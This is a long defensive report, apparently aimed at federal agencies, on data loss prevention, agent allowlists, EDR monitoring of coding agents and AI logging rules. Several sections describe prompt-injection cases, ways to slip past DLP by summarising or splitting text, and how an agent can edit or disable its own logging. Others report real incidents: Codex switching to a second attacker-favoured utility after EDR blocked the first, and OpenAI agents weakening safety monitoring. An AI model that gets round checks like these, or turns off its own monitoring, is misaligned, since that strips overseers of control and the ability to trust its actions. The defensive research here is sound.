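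DLP in the browser reads the text before the browser encrypts it. It can often tell which account the officer has signed in to, so it can allow a paste into the agency's chatbot account and block the same paste into a personal one. But it has to recognise the chatbot's text box, and a redesign of the page can make the check fail without warning. The security team should repeat its test with an invented phrase after major updates.

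DLP software on the device may also track where text came from. If the officer copies a paragraph out of a file marked CUI, the software can block the paste even though the paragraph itself has no marking. It can't trace the paragraph to the file if the officer retypes it.

The proxy in front of the model needs no substitute certificate because applications are set up to connect to it. OMB requires agencies to encrypt internal traffic too, so the application encrypts its request to the proxy, which decrypts it as the intended recipient. The proxy can then inspect documents that the application added to the user's question and that the user may never have read. It can't inspect what users send to a chatbot's public website or to an assistant that runs entirely inside its vendor's cloud.

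Wherever the agency inspects prompts, it should decide early how much of a flagged prompt to keep. An alert that quotes the prompt copies the CUI into the alert system, which then needs the same protection as the original file.

### How DLP recognises sensitive text

The simplest DLP rules look for patterns, such as nine digits grouped like a Social Security number. Payment card numbers contain a check digit, which lets software reject most random strings of the right length. Social Security numbers have none, so a rule for them usually works better if it also looks for nearby words such as "SSN". Pattern matching is fast and takes little computing power, but it can miss sensitive documents such as bid evaluations, which may contain nothing with a fixed format.

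Fingerprinting software detects text copied from known documents. It splits each document into overlapping runs of, for example, eight words, and stores a short code calculated from each run. It does the same with outgoing text and counts the matches. A pasted paragraph matches on nearly every run. A run matches only if all eight words are unchanged, so if someone changes one word in eight at random, about (7/8)⁸, or 34%, of the runs still match. If they change one word in three, about (2/3)⁸, or 4%, match. A summary may share no runs with the original. The team can set the software to alert on fewer matches, but standard contract clauses will then trigger it because they appear in thousands of harmless documents.

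If data has already been labeled, DLP can check the labels instead of interpreting the text. NSA's *Data Pillar* starts with an inventory so that owners can tag data and protect it according to risk. *Zero Trust Maturity Data Pillar*, from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, reproduces a maturity table that places DLP based on labels or other fixed attributes at the third of four levels, and DLP that dynamically blocks suspected leaks only at the fourth. An agency without reliable labels is therefore not unusually far behind, but it will have to rely on weaker evidence.

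A trained classifier learns from examples of sensitive and harmless text, then gives each prompt a score. The agency chooses the score that triggers an alert. A classifier has the best chance of recognising a reworded bid evaluation because it can respond to the subject as well as the exact words. But whether text is CUI can depend on its origin. The same sentence about a company's prices may be protected in an evaluation and public in a press release, and no classifier can tell which applies from the sentence alone.

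Summarizing text or splitting it across several prompts weakens both keyword rules and fingerprints, according to NHIMG, an industry publication on AI identity. An officer may evade these controls without meaning to by pasting an approved assistant's summary into another service. A label that carries over from the original text to the summary would help, but only if both products preserve it.

### The alerts from 600,000 prompts

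Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if sensitive prompts are rare. Suppose an agency's staff send 600,000 prompts a day to AI services that aren't authorised for CUI, and 0.1% of the prompts contain some. The detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The numbers are invented, but the calculation works for any agency that can estimate its own:

- Prompts with CUI: 600,000 × 0.001 = 600
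- True alerts: 600 × 0.95 = 570
- False alerts: 599,400 × 0.01 = 5,994
- Share of alerts that are real: 570 ÷ (570 + 5,994) ≈ 8.7%

In one day, this detector raises 6,564 alerts and misses 30 prompts containing CUI, even though a vendor could truthfully call it 99% accurate. If each alert takes five minutes to review, the day's alerts take 547 hours, which is a full day's work for 68 analysts.

Catching more of the CUI would barely change the proportion of alerts that are real. A detector that missed nothing would produce 600 true alerts and the same 5,994 false ones, so 9.1% would be real. The false-alarm rate matters far more because about a thousand times as many prompts lack CUI as contain it. For half the alerts to be real, that rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.095%.

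The agency can also change what happens after the detector flags something, or where it runs. The table adds some further invented assumptions.

| Approach | Alerts for analysts each day | Real ones | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts review everything | 6,564 | 570 | 8.7% |
| Tool warns the user; analysts review the warnings people override | 5,023 | 228 | 4.5% |
| Tool redacts identifiers automatically; analysts review the rest | 3,938 | 342 | 8.7% |
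| Detector runs only in offices that handle CUI | 1,108 | 513 | 46% |

The second row shows the result if a warning stops 60% of the people who were about to send CUI and 20% of those who weren't. Warnings then prevent 342 leaks without any work from an analyst. But real leaks make up a smaller share of the remaining queue, because people with harmless prompts are more likely to click through. Analysts would do better to review a sample of the overrides, and everyone who overrides warnings repeatedly, than to read every override. Warnings also lose their effect as people see more of them. If 30,000 people send the 600,000 prompts, each person sees slightly more than one warning per working week, and more than 90% of those warnings are false alarms.

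For redaction, the table assumes that 40% of both true and false alerts involve identifiers, such as Social Security numbers, that software can replace with placeholders before sending the prompt. This saves review time, but about 2,400 harmless prompts a day lose an identifier that the model may have needed. Redaction also does little for a bid evaluation, where the sensitive part is the judgement about the bidders. If the project has only three bidders, removing their names may not hide who they are.

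Narrowing the scope helps most. Here, contracting, personnel and similar offices send a tenth of the prompts but 540 of the 600 that contain CUI. By covering only these offices, the agency loses 57 true alerts but avoids about 5,400 false ones. It can use warnings alone in the remaining offices. Combining the narrower scope with warnings would leave 681 overrides a day, which is enough work for about seven analysts.

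The team still has to find out what its detector misses, which it can't learn from reviewing alerts. In the original example, the detector passed more than 593,000 prompts, including 30 that it should have caught, or about one in 20,000. An analyst who read 1,000 of the passed prompts at random would probably find none of the 30 and might conclude that the detector missed nothing. The team can estimate the miss rate much better by sending realistic but invented CUI through the system, especially if some of the test documents are summaries.

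### The vendors' case against older DLP

Several companies argue that better tuning of data loss prevention (DLP) tools won't be enough. FireTail's *DLP Wasn't Built for AI. Here Are 10 Reasons It Shows* (2026) describes using DLP to control what is sent to AI services as "asking a network-era tool to solve an AI-era problem". Tenable tells customers that their existing DLP won't detect or prevent AI security risks. Cato Networks (2026) argues more narrowly that finding an application, allowing or blocking it, and applying DLP rules works for ordinary online software but not for AI prompts, responses and actions. All three companies sell products meant to fill the gap they describe.

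Microsoft, which sells DLP, gives the opposite advice. *A CISO's Guide to Securing AI* (bryanlopez, 2025), a post on the company's public sector blog, tells federal security chiefs to use DLP and endpoint protection to stop people copying or pasting sensitive data into consumer AI apps. The post doesn't measure how well this works, and Tenable's post describes ways DLP can fail without measuring how often it does.

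Part of the disagreement is about where the software runs. DTEX (2026) says traditional tools can't monitor the contents of prompts and recommends data loss prevention (DLP) in the browser. A gateway that doesn't decrypt traffic can't inspect prompts, but the problem is its placement, which an agency may be able to fix with a product it already owns.

The critics are right that patterns and fingerprints cope badly with reworded text. They are also right that DLP won't fix a folder that too many people can open and can't determine whether an agent should delete a file. Still, much accidental leakage is probably simpler than their examples. Older DLP can catch a spreadsheet of Social Security numbers or an upload with its CUI marking intact. In the supercomputer tests by Li and colleagues, network DLP caught two of the four attacks by hijacked agents. That result justifies keeping it on, but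 not relying on it.

Before buying a replacement, an agency can ask the vendor to test it on a labelled sample of the agency's prompts, inside the agency's systems, and report the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. Halving the false alarms in the example above would be a real improvement, but 84% of the alerts would still be false.

### Allowlists and borrowed credentials for agents

DLP is weakest when an agent sends the data, because the agent may combine text from many places and send it through a tool. The destination can also vary. In Tenable's example, an agent that converts euros to dollars may look up the rate on a different website each time. The agency can give that agent one approved source of exchange rates and block all its other connections at the network. This egress allowlist still works after a hidden instruction has misled the agent, because the firewall doesn't interpret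 the agent's text.

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) sets out allowlists for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. Maiti is a security executive at Commure and the founder of a security firm. The agents use OpenClaw, an open-source framework that lets them run commands, handle files and send messages. Under the design, research and development agents may contact only Anthropic's model service, the code host GitHub and the project tracker Linear. Operations agents may contact only that model service and the messaging services Slack and Telegram. The network blocks and logs any other connection.

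The design also keeps passwords and access keys away from the agents. A small program called a sidecar runs beside each agent and holds its credentials:

1. The agent sends the sidecar a request without a key.
2. The sidecar checks the destination, the size of the request and how often the agent has been asking.
3. If the request passes, the sidecar adds the key and forwards it.
4. The outside service answers, and the sidecar passes the answer back.

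An attacker who controls the agent can still misuse the services it is allowed to reach, but can't copy the key and use it from another computer. The size limit also slows bulk theft.

The two remaining layers are a sandbox for each agent and a scheme that labels outside text as untrusted before the model reads it. Maiti considers the labelling the most brittle layer because it depends on the model following instructions. The sandbox adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, which is small compared with the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds the model takes to respond. Reading files in sequence takes about 20% to 40% longer in the sandbox.

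The abstract says this architecture is deployed in production and that the paper reports results from 90 days. But the dated steps in the body cover only 36 days, from 3 February to 11 March 2026, and the body describes the full four-layer system as the "current migration target". On the newest machines described in the paper, the company logged outgoing connections and filtered DNS lookups, but the agents had no individual allowlists and their credentials were still in local files.

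The results mostly describe the problem the design is meant to solve. An audit on 11 March found 12 credentials in one agent's startup file, configuration files that other users could read on two machines, and another exposed cloud key. The company fixed these four high-severity findings the same day, but four medium-severity ones stayed open. Six of the nine machines had nothing worse than low-severity findings. The audit is useful evidence that keys accumulate where agents can read them, but it didn't test the sidecar or the allowlists.

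Maiti also compares the design with eleven case studies from an earlier red-team exercise, in which researchers tried to make OpenClaw agents misbehave. Maiti counts nine of the cases as directly mitigated, but the paper's table supports only eight. Of the other three, one is outside the design's scope, one is only partly addressed, and one needs no defence because it describes agents usefully helping each other. The comparison is also theoretical, with no results from repeating the attacks on the finished system.

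Allowlists need some maintenance. Maiti notes that the IP addresses behind a service's name change, so agencies need to update the list regularly or use a control that follows the name. Developers will also ask for temporary exceptions. A more basic weakness is that an allowlist doesn't control who receives data through an approved service. An agent allowed to use a public messaging service could send a patient's record to the wrong person, so the agency should restrict the account and the recipients as well as the address.

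### A mediator that checks each call

In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (August 2026), Tran, Dhesi and colleagues at the University of Chicago try to address oversharing through approved channels. They want the network, rather than the agent, to decide what is safe to send, because anyone who manipulates the agent may also manipulate its judgement.

Tran and colleagues say that the end-to-end argument, a principle of internet design often summarised as keeping the network simple and leaving the work to the computers at either end, favours the endpoints only when they can do the job completely and correctly. An agent that an outsider can mislead can't reliably block its own leaks, so this approach need not depart from the principle.

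The researchers argue that fixed rules aren't enough, because medical details may belong in a request to a health service but not in one to a restaurant-booking service, even if the agent is allowed to use both. They use a privacy theory called contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the terms under which it is shared. They want to turn the theory's norms into checks that run on every transfer.

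In one design, each agent has a sidecar that intercepts its outgoing calls. A central control system, which the agent can't reach, supplies the rules. The sidecar sends clear cases to a rule engine and difficult ones to a second engine, which evaluates the data, the task, the user's intent and the agent's recent actions. An agent starts with no permission to send anything. Each permission it later receives covers a specific destination, type of data and purpose, and the agency can revoke it.

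A help-desk agent that repairs laptops might get these decisions:

- **Allow:** it looks up an error code on the manufacturer's support site.
- **Redact:** it sends the manufacturer a fault report, and the sidecar removes the employee's name and home address.
- **Deny:** it tries to upload the laptop's files to a site that isn't on its list.
- **Ask a person:** it wants to send the manufacturer a diagnostic file that may contain CUI.

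The paper presents a reference design and reports no tests. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could distort the context an agent supplies and so cause the second engine to approve a transfer it should block. They also say the design can't control what an outside service does with the data it receives, and that fixed rules won't be enough for agents that create new agents during a task.

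The researchers criticise other privacy defences for leaving the decision to a model, which makes enforcement probabilistic. Yet their own control system distributes a list of approved models for evaluating difficult cases. Moving the model out of the agent makes it harder to manipulate, but its answers can still be wrong.

If a mediator checks every call and wrongly denies 1% of legitimate ones, a task with 100 legitimate calls has a 63% chance of at least one wrong denial, assuming the errors are independent. So an agency would want fixed rules to decide nearly all calls and the second engine to decide only a few important ones. Mediation also requires control of the agent's network connection. As with AEGIS, an agency could not mediate the calls of a mail agent running on its vendor's servers unless the vendor provided the mediator.

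### What NIST's guardrail proof shows

Any engine that judges language will make mistakes, and NIST has published an argument that AI guardrails, the rules and filters that stop a model from answering forbidden requests, can never be free of them. In June 2026, NIST announced a proof by its senior scientist Apostol Vassilev, published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May. According to NIST, the proof shows that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts".

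Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, an earlier version of the article, adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says roughly that any sufficiently powerful, consistent set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev models a guardrail as a checker that accepts a statement only when it can verify a proof. The theorem is that for any checker, some true statement about the prompts a policy forbids has no proof the checker will accept. The argument uses the length of computer programs:

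1. Choose a large number *n*, and consider the statement "every program that prints this forbidden prompt is longer than *n*".
2. Only finitely many programs have length *n* or less, and each prints at most one prompt. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because adding harmless words to one makes another. So the statement is true of some prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could verify it for one of them. A program could then search through all the forbidden prompts and possible proofs until it found a verified case, and print that prompt.
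4. The search program needs only a fixed set of instructions plus the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits to write. For a large enough *n*, the program is shorter than *n*, yet it has printed a prompt that no program so short can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify the statement.

The first version of the argument assumes unlimited computing power and prompts of unlimited length. A second version applies to real models, which limit the length of prompts but still allow far too many to test one by one.

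The theorem alone doesn't establish Vassilev's conclusion that some hostile prompts will evade any policy. The statement the checker can't verify is about the length of programs, not whether a prompt is harmful. The theorem would apply even to a system that refused every prompt, which would be useless but impossible to evade. Vassilev's conclusion also requires the assumption that a guardrail that can't verify such statements will let some harmful prompts through.

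Experience supports that conclusion better than the theorem does. Vassilev cites the many ways people can disguise a request in ordinary language, and a large public competition in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. The proof doesn't show how to construct an attack or how often one would work. It also concerns hostile prompts entering a model, so it can't be used to estimate how much CUI a DLP tool will miss when an employee pastes it into a chatbot.

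Vassilev recommends continually searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails against each one, and preparing to limit the damage and recover when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding the next weakness take more resources than attackers have. For an agency, updates matter most for defences that interpret language, such as classifiers and a mediator's second engine. Short allowlists and credentials held outside the agent help limit the damage because they still apply after a hostile prompt has changed the model's behaviour.

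## Monitoring AI tools on staff computers

When a hostile prompt gets past an agency's guardrails, the security team has to find out what the AI agent did next. If the agent ran on a staff laptop, the best available record usually comes from endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records some actions of AI tools much better than others.

### What EDR records

EDR runs a small program, or sensor, on each computer and sends events to a central console. Four kinds of event matter most for AI tools:

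- Process starts: the program, its account, its command line, and its parent process, which is the program that started it.
- File access: mostly files that a program creates, changes or deletes. Many products skip ordinary reads because a laptop makes thousands of them a minute.
- Network connections: the program, the remote address, the time and sometimes the name of the site.
- Credential use: sign-ins, and attempts to open the stores where Windows or a browser keeps passwords.

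Detection rules search these events for patterns typical of attacks. When a rule finds a match, it can log the event silently, alert an analyst or block the action.

### A coding agent looks for a bug

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent in a terminal window why a payroll report keeps failing. The agent repeatedly calls its provider to get the next step.

| Step | What EDR typically records | What is missing |
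|---|---|---|
| Launch | The agent's program starting from the terminal, under the developer's account | The developer's request |
| Reading the project folder | Often nothing, unless the agent opens a protected password store | Which files the agent read, and whether one held a database password |
| Starting a command shell | The shell, its command line and its parent | Why the agent ran the command |
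| Calling the provider | A connection from the agent's program to the provider's address | The text and file contents sent |

The missing file reads are a large gap. In *13 million tool calls*, the software company Elastic describes logging the actions of Cursor, an AI coding tool, on more than 1,100 of its own machines from May 2026. File reads outnumbered shell commands by roughly four to one. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Endpoint DLP for Data at Rest in the Age of Local AI* (2026), Cursor indexes a developer's entire local code collection on the first day, including any access keys left in it.

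In the payroll example, EDR can distinguish the agent from its user, because the record shows the agent's program as the shell's parent. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) uses chains of parent processes like this one to trace commands back to Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Elastic argues that EDR can't make this distinction, because the agent works under the developer's account, inside programs the developer launched. That argument is stronger for an agent that runs as an extension of a code editor, since the same editor may also start the terminal in which the developer types.

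Even a clear chain of parent processes doesn't explain why a command ran. In an example from Li, Hu and colleagues' *ADR* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarise a ticket from a project tracker, and the agent reads secret login keys and makes a web request. EDR may record the request, but without the prompt, an analyst can't tell that the task didn't call for it.

### Chatbots, extensions, desktop assistants and local models

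When staff use a browser chatbot or an AI extension, EDR mostly records the browser's connection to a service. That record doesn't include the encrypted prompt or the extension's name. EDR may also record the extension's files being saved to the disk.

A desktop assistant runs as its own program, so EDR can record its launch and connections. The record is misleading when the assistant operates other software. *The AI Attribution Problem Nobody in Security Is Talking About* (2026), a post by the security consultancy SRA, gives the example of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop assistant, opening Word to edit a document. EDR then records Word as the program that changed the file, just as it would if the user had made the edit.

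SRA proposes scoring each event from 0 to 100. An action by the assistant's own program scores at least 90. An action by Word or a browser scores 50 to 79 if it involves a file the assistant touched shortly before in the same user session. The method is practical because it uses records an agency already has, but SRA publishes no error rate. If a user asks for a summary of a document and then edits the document by hand, the edit would probably get an "AI-mediated" score. An agency shouldn't discipline or clear anyone based on the score alone.

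CrowdStrike warns that a model running on the laptop may generate no network records. EDR can still record the program that runs the model, and perhaps the arrival of a very large model file. If an agent uses the local model, EDR can record the commands the agent starts, as it would for any other agent.

For all these tools, EDR records nothing beyond the computer's own connections, so it doesn't cover processing on a provider's servers, transfers between clouds, or activity on personal devices.

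### What the 2026 measurements show

Coding agents already trigger EDR rules written for intruders. Sophos examined one week of records from its customers' Windows machines in June 2026. Rules against credential theft made up 56.2% of the blocks on activity agents started, counted by machine, and rules against suspicious ways of running code made up 28.8%. Many of the credential blocks involved programs decrypting passwords or other sensitive data stored in a browser. In one case, the cause was an add-on that lets Claude Code control a browser.

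In another case, Codex tried to download the Python installer from Python's official website using a Windows certificate utility that attackers often misuse to download files. After EDR blocked several attempts, Codex switched to a second Windows utility that attackers also favour, and EDR blocked that too. Analysts have long treated this kind of switching as a sign of a human intruder.

Attackers use the same tools. The Hacker News (2026) describes an earlier Sophos case in which an attacker had AI agents build malware and test it against EDR products. A security team can't assume an alert is harmless just because it involves a coding agent.

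Sophos reports shares of rule hits but not how many agents ran or how many actions they took, so its figures can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested detection more directly on one Windows laptop. They wrote 12 programs that imitate agents by contacting a model provider and running harmless commands. They also ran nine ordinary workloads. Three of these were "behavioural twins", which used the same scripts as the imitation agents but contacted a non-AI service, such as an index of Python software.

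One rule flagged any script-running program that had an encrypted web connection and had started a shell. It caught nine of the 12 agents but also flagged four of the nine ordinary workloads, including all three twins. No rule of this kind can tell an agent from its twin, because the two differ only in the service they contact.

The researchers' own tool, Agent Detector, also checks whether that service is a known AI provider. It caught all 12 agents in most runs and flagged none of the nine ordinary workloads. These results overstate how well the tool works, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge, because they had corrected it after seeing it fail some of the same tests, and they scanned each agent within seconds of its launch. When they scanned an agent with intermittent connections at 40 random moments, they found it only 15 times. The tool also missed an agent that ran for five seconds and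 one inside a Linux environment on the laptop. Nine ordinary workloads are also too few to show that false alarms are rare, since a detector that wrongly flagged 28% of such workloads would still make no errors on nine of them about one time in twenty.

Uber's system, ADR, collects the evidence that EDR lacks. Every hour, its sensor reads the session files that the coding agents Cursor, Claude Code and Cline leave on a computer, and reconstructs the user's prompts, the agent's written reasoning and its actions. A lightweight model screens every event, and a more thorough one investigates the suspicious ones and can look up a tool's source code, known attacks and company policy. When the paper was written, Uber had been running ADR for over ten months, and it had reached more than 7,200 machines.

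On a test set drawn from Uber's records, ADR detected 67% of 42 attacks and raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks. On a public set of prompt-injection tests, it detected every attack, with three false alarms in 93 tasks. Li, Hu and colleagues accepted missing some attacks to avoid false alarms, which is sensible for a system that handles over 10,000 sessions a day. But having no false alarms in 260 tasks doesn't rule out a false-alarm rate of 1%, which would mean about 100 false alarms a day if real sessions resemble the test tasks.

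These studies tested purpose-built tools. No one appears to have published how often a commercial EDR product detects harmful actions by real coding agents, or how often it flags harmless ones, so an agency has to measure both rates in its own trial.

### Adapting EDR to AI tools

The simplest adaptation is an inventory that compares programs and extensions with a list of known AI tools. Microsoft's EDR product, Defender, now includes an inventory that recognises more than 20 AI agents on Windows and Mac computers. Folders left behind by removed tools are likely to cause false alarms, and the laptop in the Canale and Soulis study had such folders from three tools. It was also running background services for two desktop assistants, which run whether or not anyone uses the assistant. The inventory should therefore distinguish between tools that are present, running and used by a person. It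 will also miss many home-made agents, because a short script may appear only as Python.

With a rule tied to a parent process, whether a command triggers an alert depends partly on which program started it. Such a rule might flag a coding agent's shell opening the browser's password store but not the same agent running software tests. Browser automation will cause false alarms, as in the Sophos case. Exempting everything a trusted agent starts would stop them, but it would also exempt any commands an attacker tricks the agent into running. Sophos recommends adjusting some rules for known agents and leaving others unchanged, since decrypting stored passwords is risky whoever does it.

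These rules work better alongside other evidence. In a July 2026 case, Elastic found one computer through both a set of alerts and a reputation check on a web domain the agent had contacted. The alerts included one from a rule that detects AI tools installing programs that restart automatically. Analysts used the alerts and the domain check to reconstruct one sequence of events on the machine, which had already produced three days of alerts, many of them about tunnelling and VPN software.

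Separate accounts for agents make it easier to tell an agent's actions from the developer's, but at first existing rules may flag a new account as an intruder when it opens the developer's files or works at night. An isolated workspace, such as a virtual machine, can hide an agent from software on the laptop, as the Linux environment did in the Canale and Soulis tests. The agency therefore needs a sensor inside the workspace as well as on the laptop. If the agency creates a new workspace for each task, it should register each one automatically, because an unregistered workspace may trigger an alert about an unknown computer.

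Monitoring tools can use a baseline to compare an agent's activity with its own normal behaviour. In an example from Elastic, agents on one machine usually read about four credential files a day, then make 20 such reads in an hour, outside the project folder. A new project, a software update or the indexing on an agent's first day could cause a similar jump. Rarity alone is a poor signal. Elastic found its developers using more than 300 servers that supply agents with extra tools, and 86% of those servers had only one or two users each. A rule that alerted on every rarely used server would mostly flag normal work.

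Automatic isolation cuts a computer off from the network, usually leaving only its link to the EDR console. It can stop a theft in progress, but every false alarm disrupts someone's work. If Sophos's customer had isolated machines after repeated blocked downloads, a developer would have lost network access because an agent tried to install Python. Stopping the agent's process is a better first response to most alerts. Microsoft now offers a way to automatically block malicious actions by Claude Code and GitHub's command-line agent. The team can reserve isolation for stronger combinations of signals, such as an agent opening a password store and then contacting an unfamiliar address.

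Isolating the laptop won't stop an agent that runs on a vendor's servers. For that, the team has to revoke the agent's token.

### Keeping the monitor out of the agent's reach

An agent that runs with a developer's rights can usually change whatever the developer can change. If the developer is an administrator, that may include the settings for logging the agent's actions. An attacker could use a hidden instruction to make the agent turn off logging before it takes a file. The agent could also do this without an attacker, for example because a security check is slowing the build it has to repair. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that in two recent cases, its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

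Elastic's logging illustrates the weakness. Cursor runs a small script at set points, such as before a shell command, to write a line to a log. A developer with administrator rights can edit or remove the script, and on a Mac the user can alter the log before it leaves the machine. If the script crashes, Cursor carries on by default. Elastic accepted these weaknesses because it didn't want a logging fault to stop anyone's work.

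An agency can protect its monitoring with a few measures:

- Run agents without administrator rights, and let only a separate account change the sensor's settings.
- Send events off the computer quickly, to a store that neither the agent nor its user can edit.
- Alert when a computer is active but its agent log has gone quiet.
- Compare the agent's log with EDR, and investigate commands that appear only in EDR.

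The alert on quiet logs will also raise false alarms. Cursor reads its logging settings only when it starts, so Elastic's machines sent nothing until people restarted the program. A developer who didn't use the agent that day will also trigger the alert. Comparing the two records is more informative because they come from different software. SRA similarly argues for using EDR as an independent source of evidence, since an AI vendor's log comes from the product under investigation.

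### How many federal computers have EDR

The latest published count of EDR sensors is almost two years old. CISA's *Securing Federal Networks*, an undated page apparently from around January 2025, reports more than 920,000 across 51 civilian agencies. CISA calls the sensors "agents", but they are not AI agents. The page doesn't say how many computers those agencies have, so readers can't use it to work out what share is protected. Agencies may not know the total themselves, since most of those GAO reviewed had not met all of OMB's inventory requirements.

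CISA's Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM) programme has supported much of this work. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2012 to help agencies buy monitoring tools at reduced cost. The department provides the initial funding, and agencies then pay to run the tools. The tools send data to a dashboard at each agency, which CISA's federal dashboard can query. In June 2026, MeriTalk reported that CDM's manager, Matt House, said the programme had finished helping agencies deploy EDR. House gave no new count in the report, and some computers may still lack a working sensor.

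CISA also wants to search agencies' EDR records directly, through its Persistent Access Capability. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) found that by March 2025 only five of the 23 large civilian agencies had fully joined, and another five had partly joined. OMB told agencies in a 2021 memorandum to give CISA this access, but CISA has no authority to make them join. GAO recommended that CISA bring in all the willing agencies. CISA expected to finish this by the end of January 2026, but GAO still listed the recommendation as open in May.

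Fifteen of the 23 agencies also told GAO that they had trouble with CDM's running costs. The fiscal 2027 budget request would add $66 million for CDM purchases, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

None of these figures measures how well agencies monitor AI tools. A laptop with a sensor can count toward the 920,000 even if the security team has no rule for coding agents and no list of browser extensions.

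### What the records reveal about staff

Federal computers normally display a notice at sign-in that the agency may monitor their use. But the notice doesn't settle how much the agency should collect or who may look at it. Canale and Soulis point out that even a list of active AI tools, if collected hourly, can become a timeline of when a person works with an AI agent. A manager could misuse that timeline to judge how hard someone works.

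Prompts can reveal private matters, since an employee might ask an assistant how to word a complaint about a supervisor or request leave for medical treatment. Uber's ADR collects prompts, which help it recognise when an agent departs from its user's request. It has found hundreds of exposed passwords and keys. Elastic chose not to collect prompts, model answers or file contents. It logs commands, file paths and tool names, so an investigator can establish what the agent did but may have to ask the user why.

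Elastic also limited access to the small team that runs the system, and published an internal page explaining what it collects before it began monitoring the whole company. Elastic says staff asked about unusual cases but didn't object to the monitoring itself. Microsoft's deployment guidance for discovering local AI agents, which Canale and Soulis quote, describes scans that run without notifying users. Canale and Soulis's own tool shows each user a notice about the AI policy and the approved alternatives, though a false alarm interrupts someone who has done nothing wrong.

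Elastic's narrower approach is a good starting point for most agencies on staff computers. They can collect full prompts where the risk justifies it, such as on machines that handle CUI, and let only named investigators read them, and only for a recorded reason. Agencies also have to protect whistleblowers. In 2012 the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against federal whistleblowers, warned agencies that monitoring must not interfere with confidential disclosures to it or to inspectors general. An employee may now draft such a disclosure with an AI assistant, so the agency needs a rule for what an analyst does after finding one.

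## Logging AI use so that it can be investigated

An agency that doesn't store the text of prompts may be unable to tell a bidder, after a leak, whether the bidder's prices reached a chatbot. But storing that text creates the risk that an analyst will come across a whistleblower's draft. EDR tools seldom record what staff send, so investigators depend mostly on the AI service's own log or on a proxy in front of the model. Federal logging policy changed in 2026, and agencies now have to decide what those logs should hold.

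### What M-26-14 requires

Vought issued OMB's current logging memorandum, M-26-14, on 22 May 2026. It rescinded M-21-31, the 2021 memorandum under which OMB graded agencies on four tiers of event logging. The log-software company Splunk says the old rules required agencies to keep logs for 30 months, and it describes the list of required log types as exhaustive. Vought justified the change by saying that keeping vast quantities of logs without a clear use had proved neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies.

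GAO found in December 2023 that 20 of 23 agencies had missed that August's deadline for reaching the top tier of the old standard, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). Agencies blamed a lack of staff, technical difficulties and limits on sharing threat information. A shorter list of requirements helps more with the technical difficulties than with the lack of staff.

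M-26-14 has two objectives. The first is continuous event monitoring, in which the security operations centre (SOC) watches activity in real time and responds to anything unusual. The second is "threat hunting, investigation, response, and forensics", which covers working out what happened after a known or suspected compromise.

For monitoring, agencies must keep logs searchable for six months, meaning analysts can run searches and detection rules on them immediately. For investigation, logs must be retrievable for a year, which allows an extra step such as copying them back from an archive. The logs must also support eleven activities. The right-hand column of this table applies these activities to AI services, which the memorandum itself doesn't do.

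| Activity the logs must support | What it could mean for an AI service |
|---|---|
| Determine which identity performed an operation | Whether the officer or an agent acted |
| Determine source and destination addresses and session details | Which machine contacted which service |
| Identify data that someone accessed, changed or destroyed | Which files the assistant retrieved |
| Identify changes to privileges | Who approved a connector, and for what |
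| Identify equipment added, removed or changed | A new workspace for a coding agent |
| Monitor suspicious activity that security tools flag | Alerts from DLP, EDR or the model's own filters |
| Hunt for known signs of compromise | Addresses or hidden instructions from earlier attacks |
| Hunt for unusual behaviour by systems or users | An agent reading far more than its task needs |
| Determine the quantity and types of data affected | What left, and how much of it |
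| Determine how an attacker got in and moved around | The email that carried a hidden instruction |
| Generate automated alerts for all of these | Rules that run on the AI log as well as on network logs |

The memorandum describes AI as a tool that speeds up attackers and as a way for agencies to improve their monitoring. It does not tell agencies to log prompts. The best argument for logging them comes from the ninth activity, because a record of times, addresses and sizes can show how much data leaked, but usually not what type.

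The requirements apply to systems that the agency runs or that others run on its behalf, so they plausibly cover a chatbot the agency has bought but not an employee's personal account. They exclude national security systems and certain Defense Department and intelligence systems.

### Deadlines and maturity levels

CISA published its Logging Reference Architecture, the detailed companion to the memorandum, on 20 August 2026, the last day Vought had allowed. Agencies' deadlines ran from that date. Edwards (2026), in *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture*, reports that CISA also supplied a template for the logging plan that each agency had to submit by 18 November.

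| Due | Requirement | Inventoried assets with the required logs | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2026 | Agency Logging Plan | – | – |
| 18 December 2026 | Level 1 | 50% | 6 months retrievable |
| 16 February 2027 | Level 2 | 80% | 12 months retrievable |
| 6 July 2027 | Level 3 | 90% | 3 months searchable, 12 retrievable |
| No initial deadline | Level 4 | 95% | 6 months searchable, 12 retrievable |

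Each system is also graded on the completeness of its asset inventory, the range of its alerts, and the protection of its logs. Its overall level is the lowest of its five grades, so a system with a poor inventory gets a low level even if its log retention is excellent.

Level 3 requires only three months of searchable logs, although the memorandum's minimum baseline is six. An agency could therefore report "Advanced" next July without meeting the baseline. Barmettler (2026), in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*, sensibly advises agencies to design for the baseline. With six months of searchable AI logs, an analyst in July could search February's prompts immediately instead of waiting for someone to restore them.

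The scoring can also miss AI use entirely. The percentages are based on assets in the agency's inventory, and only the logs its own plan calls for are counted. An agency that left AI services out of both could reach Level 3 without logging any prompts. Vought expects agencies to update their plans periodically, so a team that omitted AI in November can still add it.

### Whether agencies have to log prompts

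According to Barmettler, the architecture advises agencies to log five things about AI systems:

- user prompts
- system prompts, the standing instructions that a provider or agency gives the model
- model outputs
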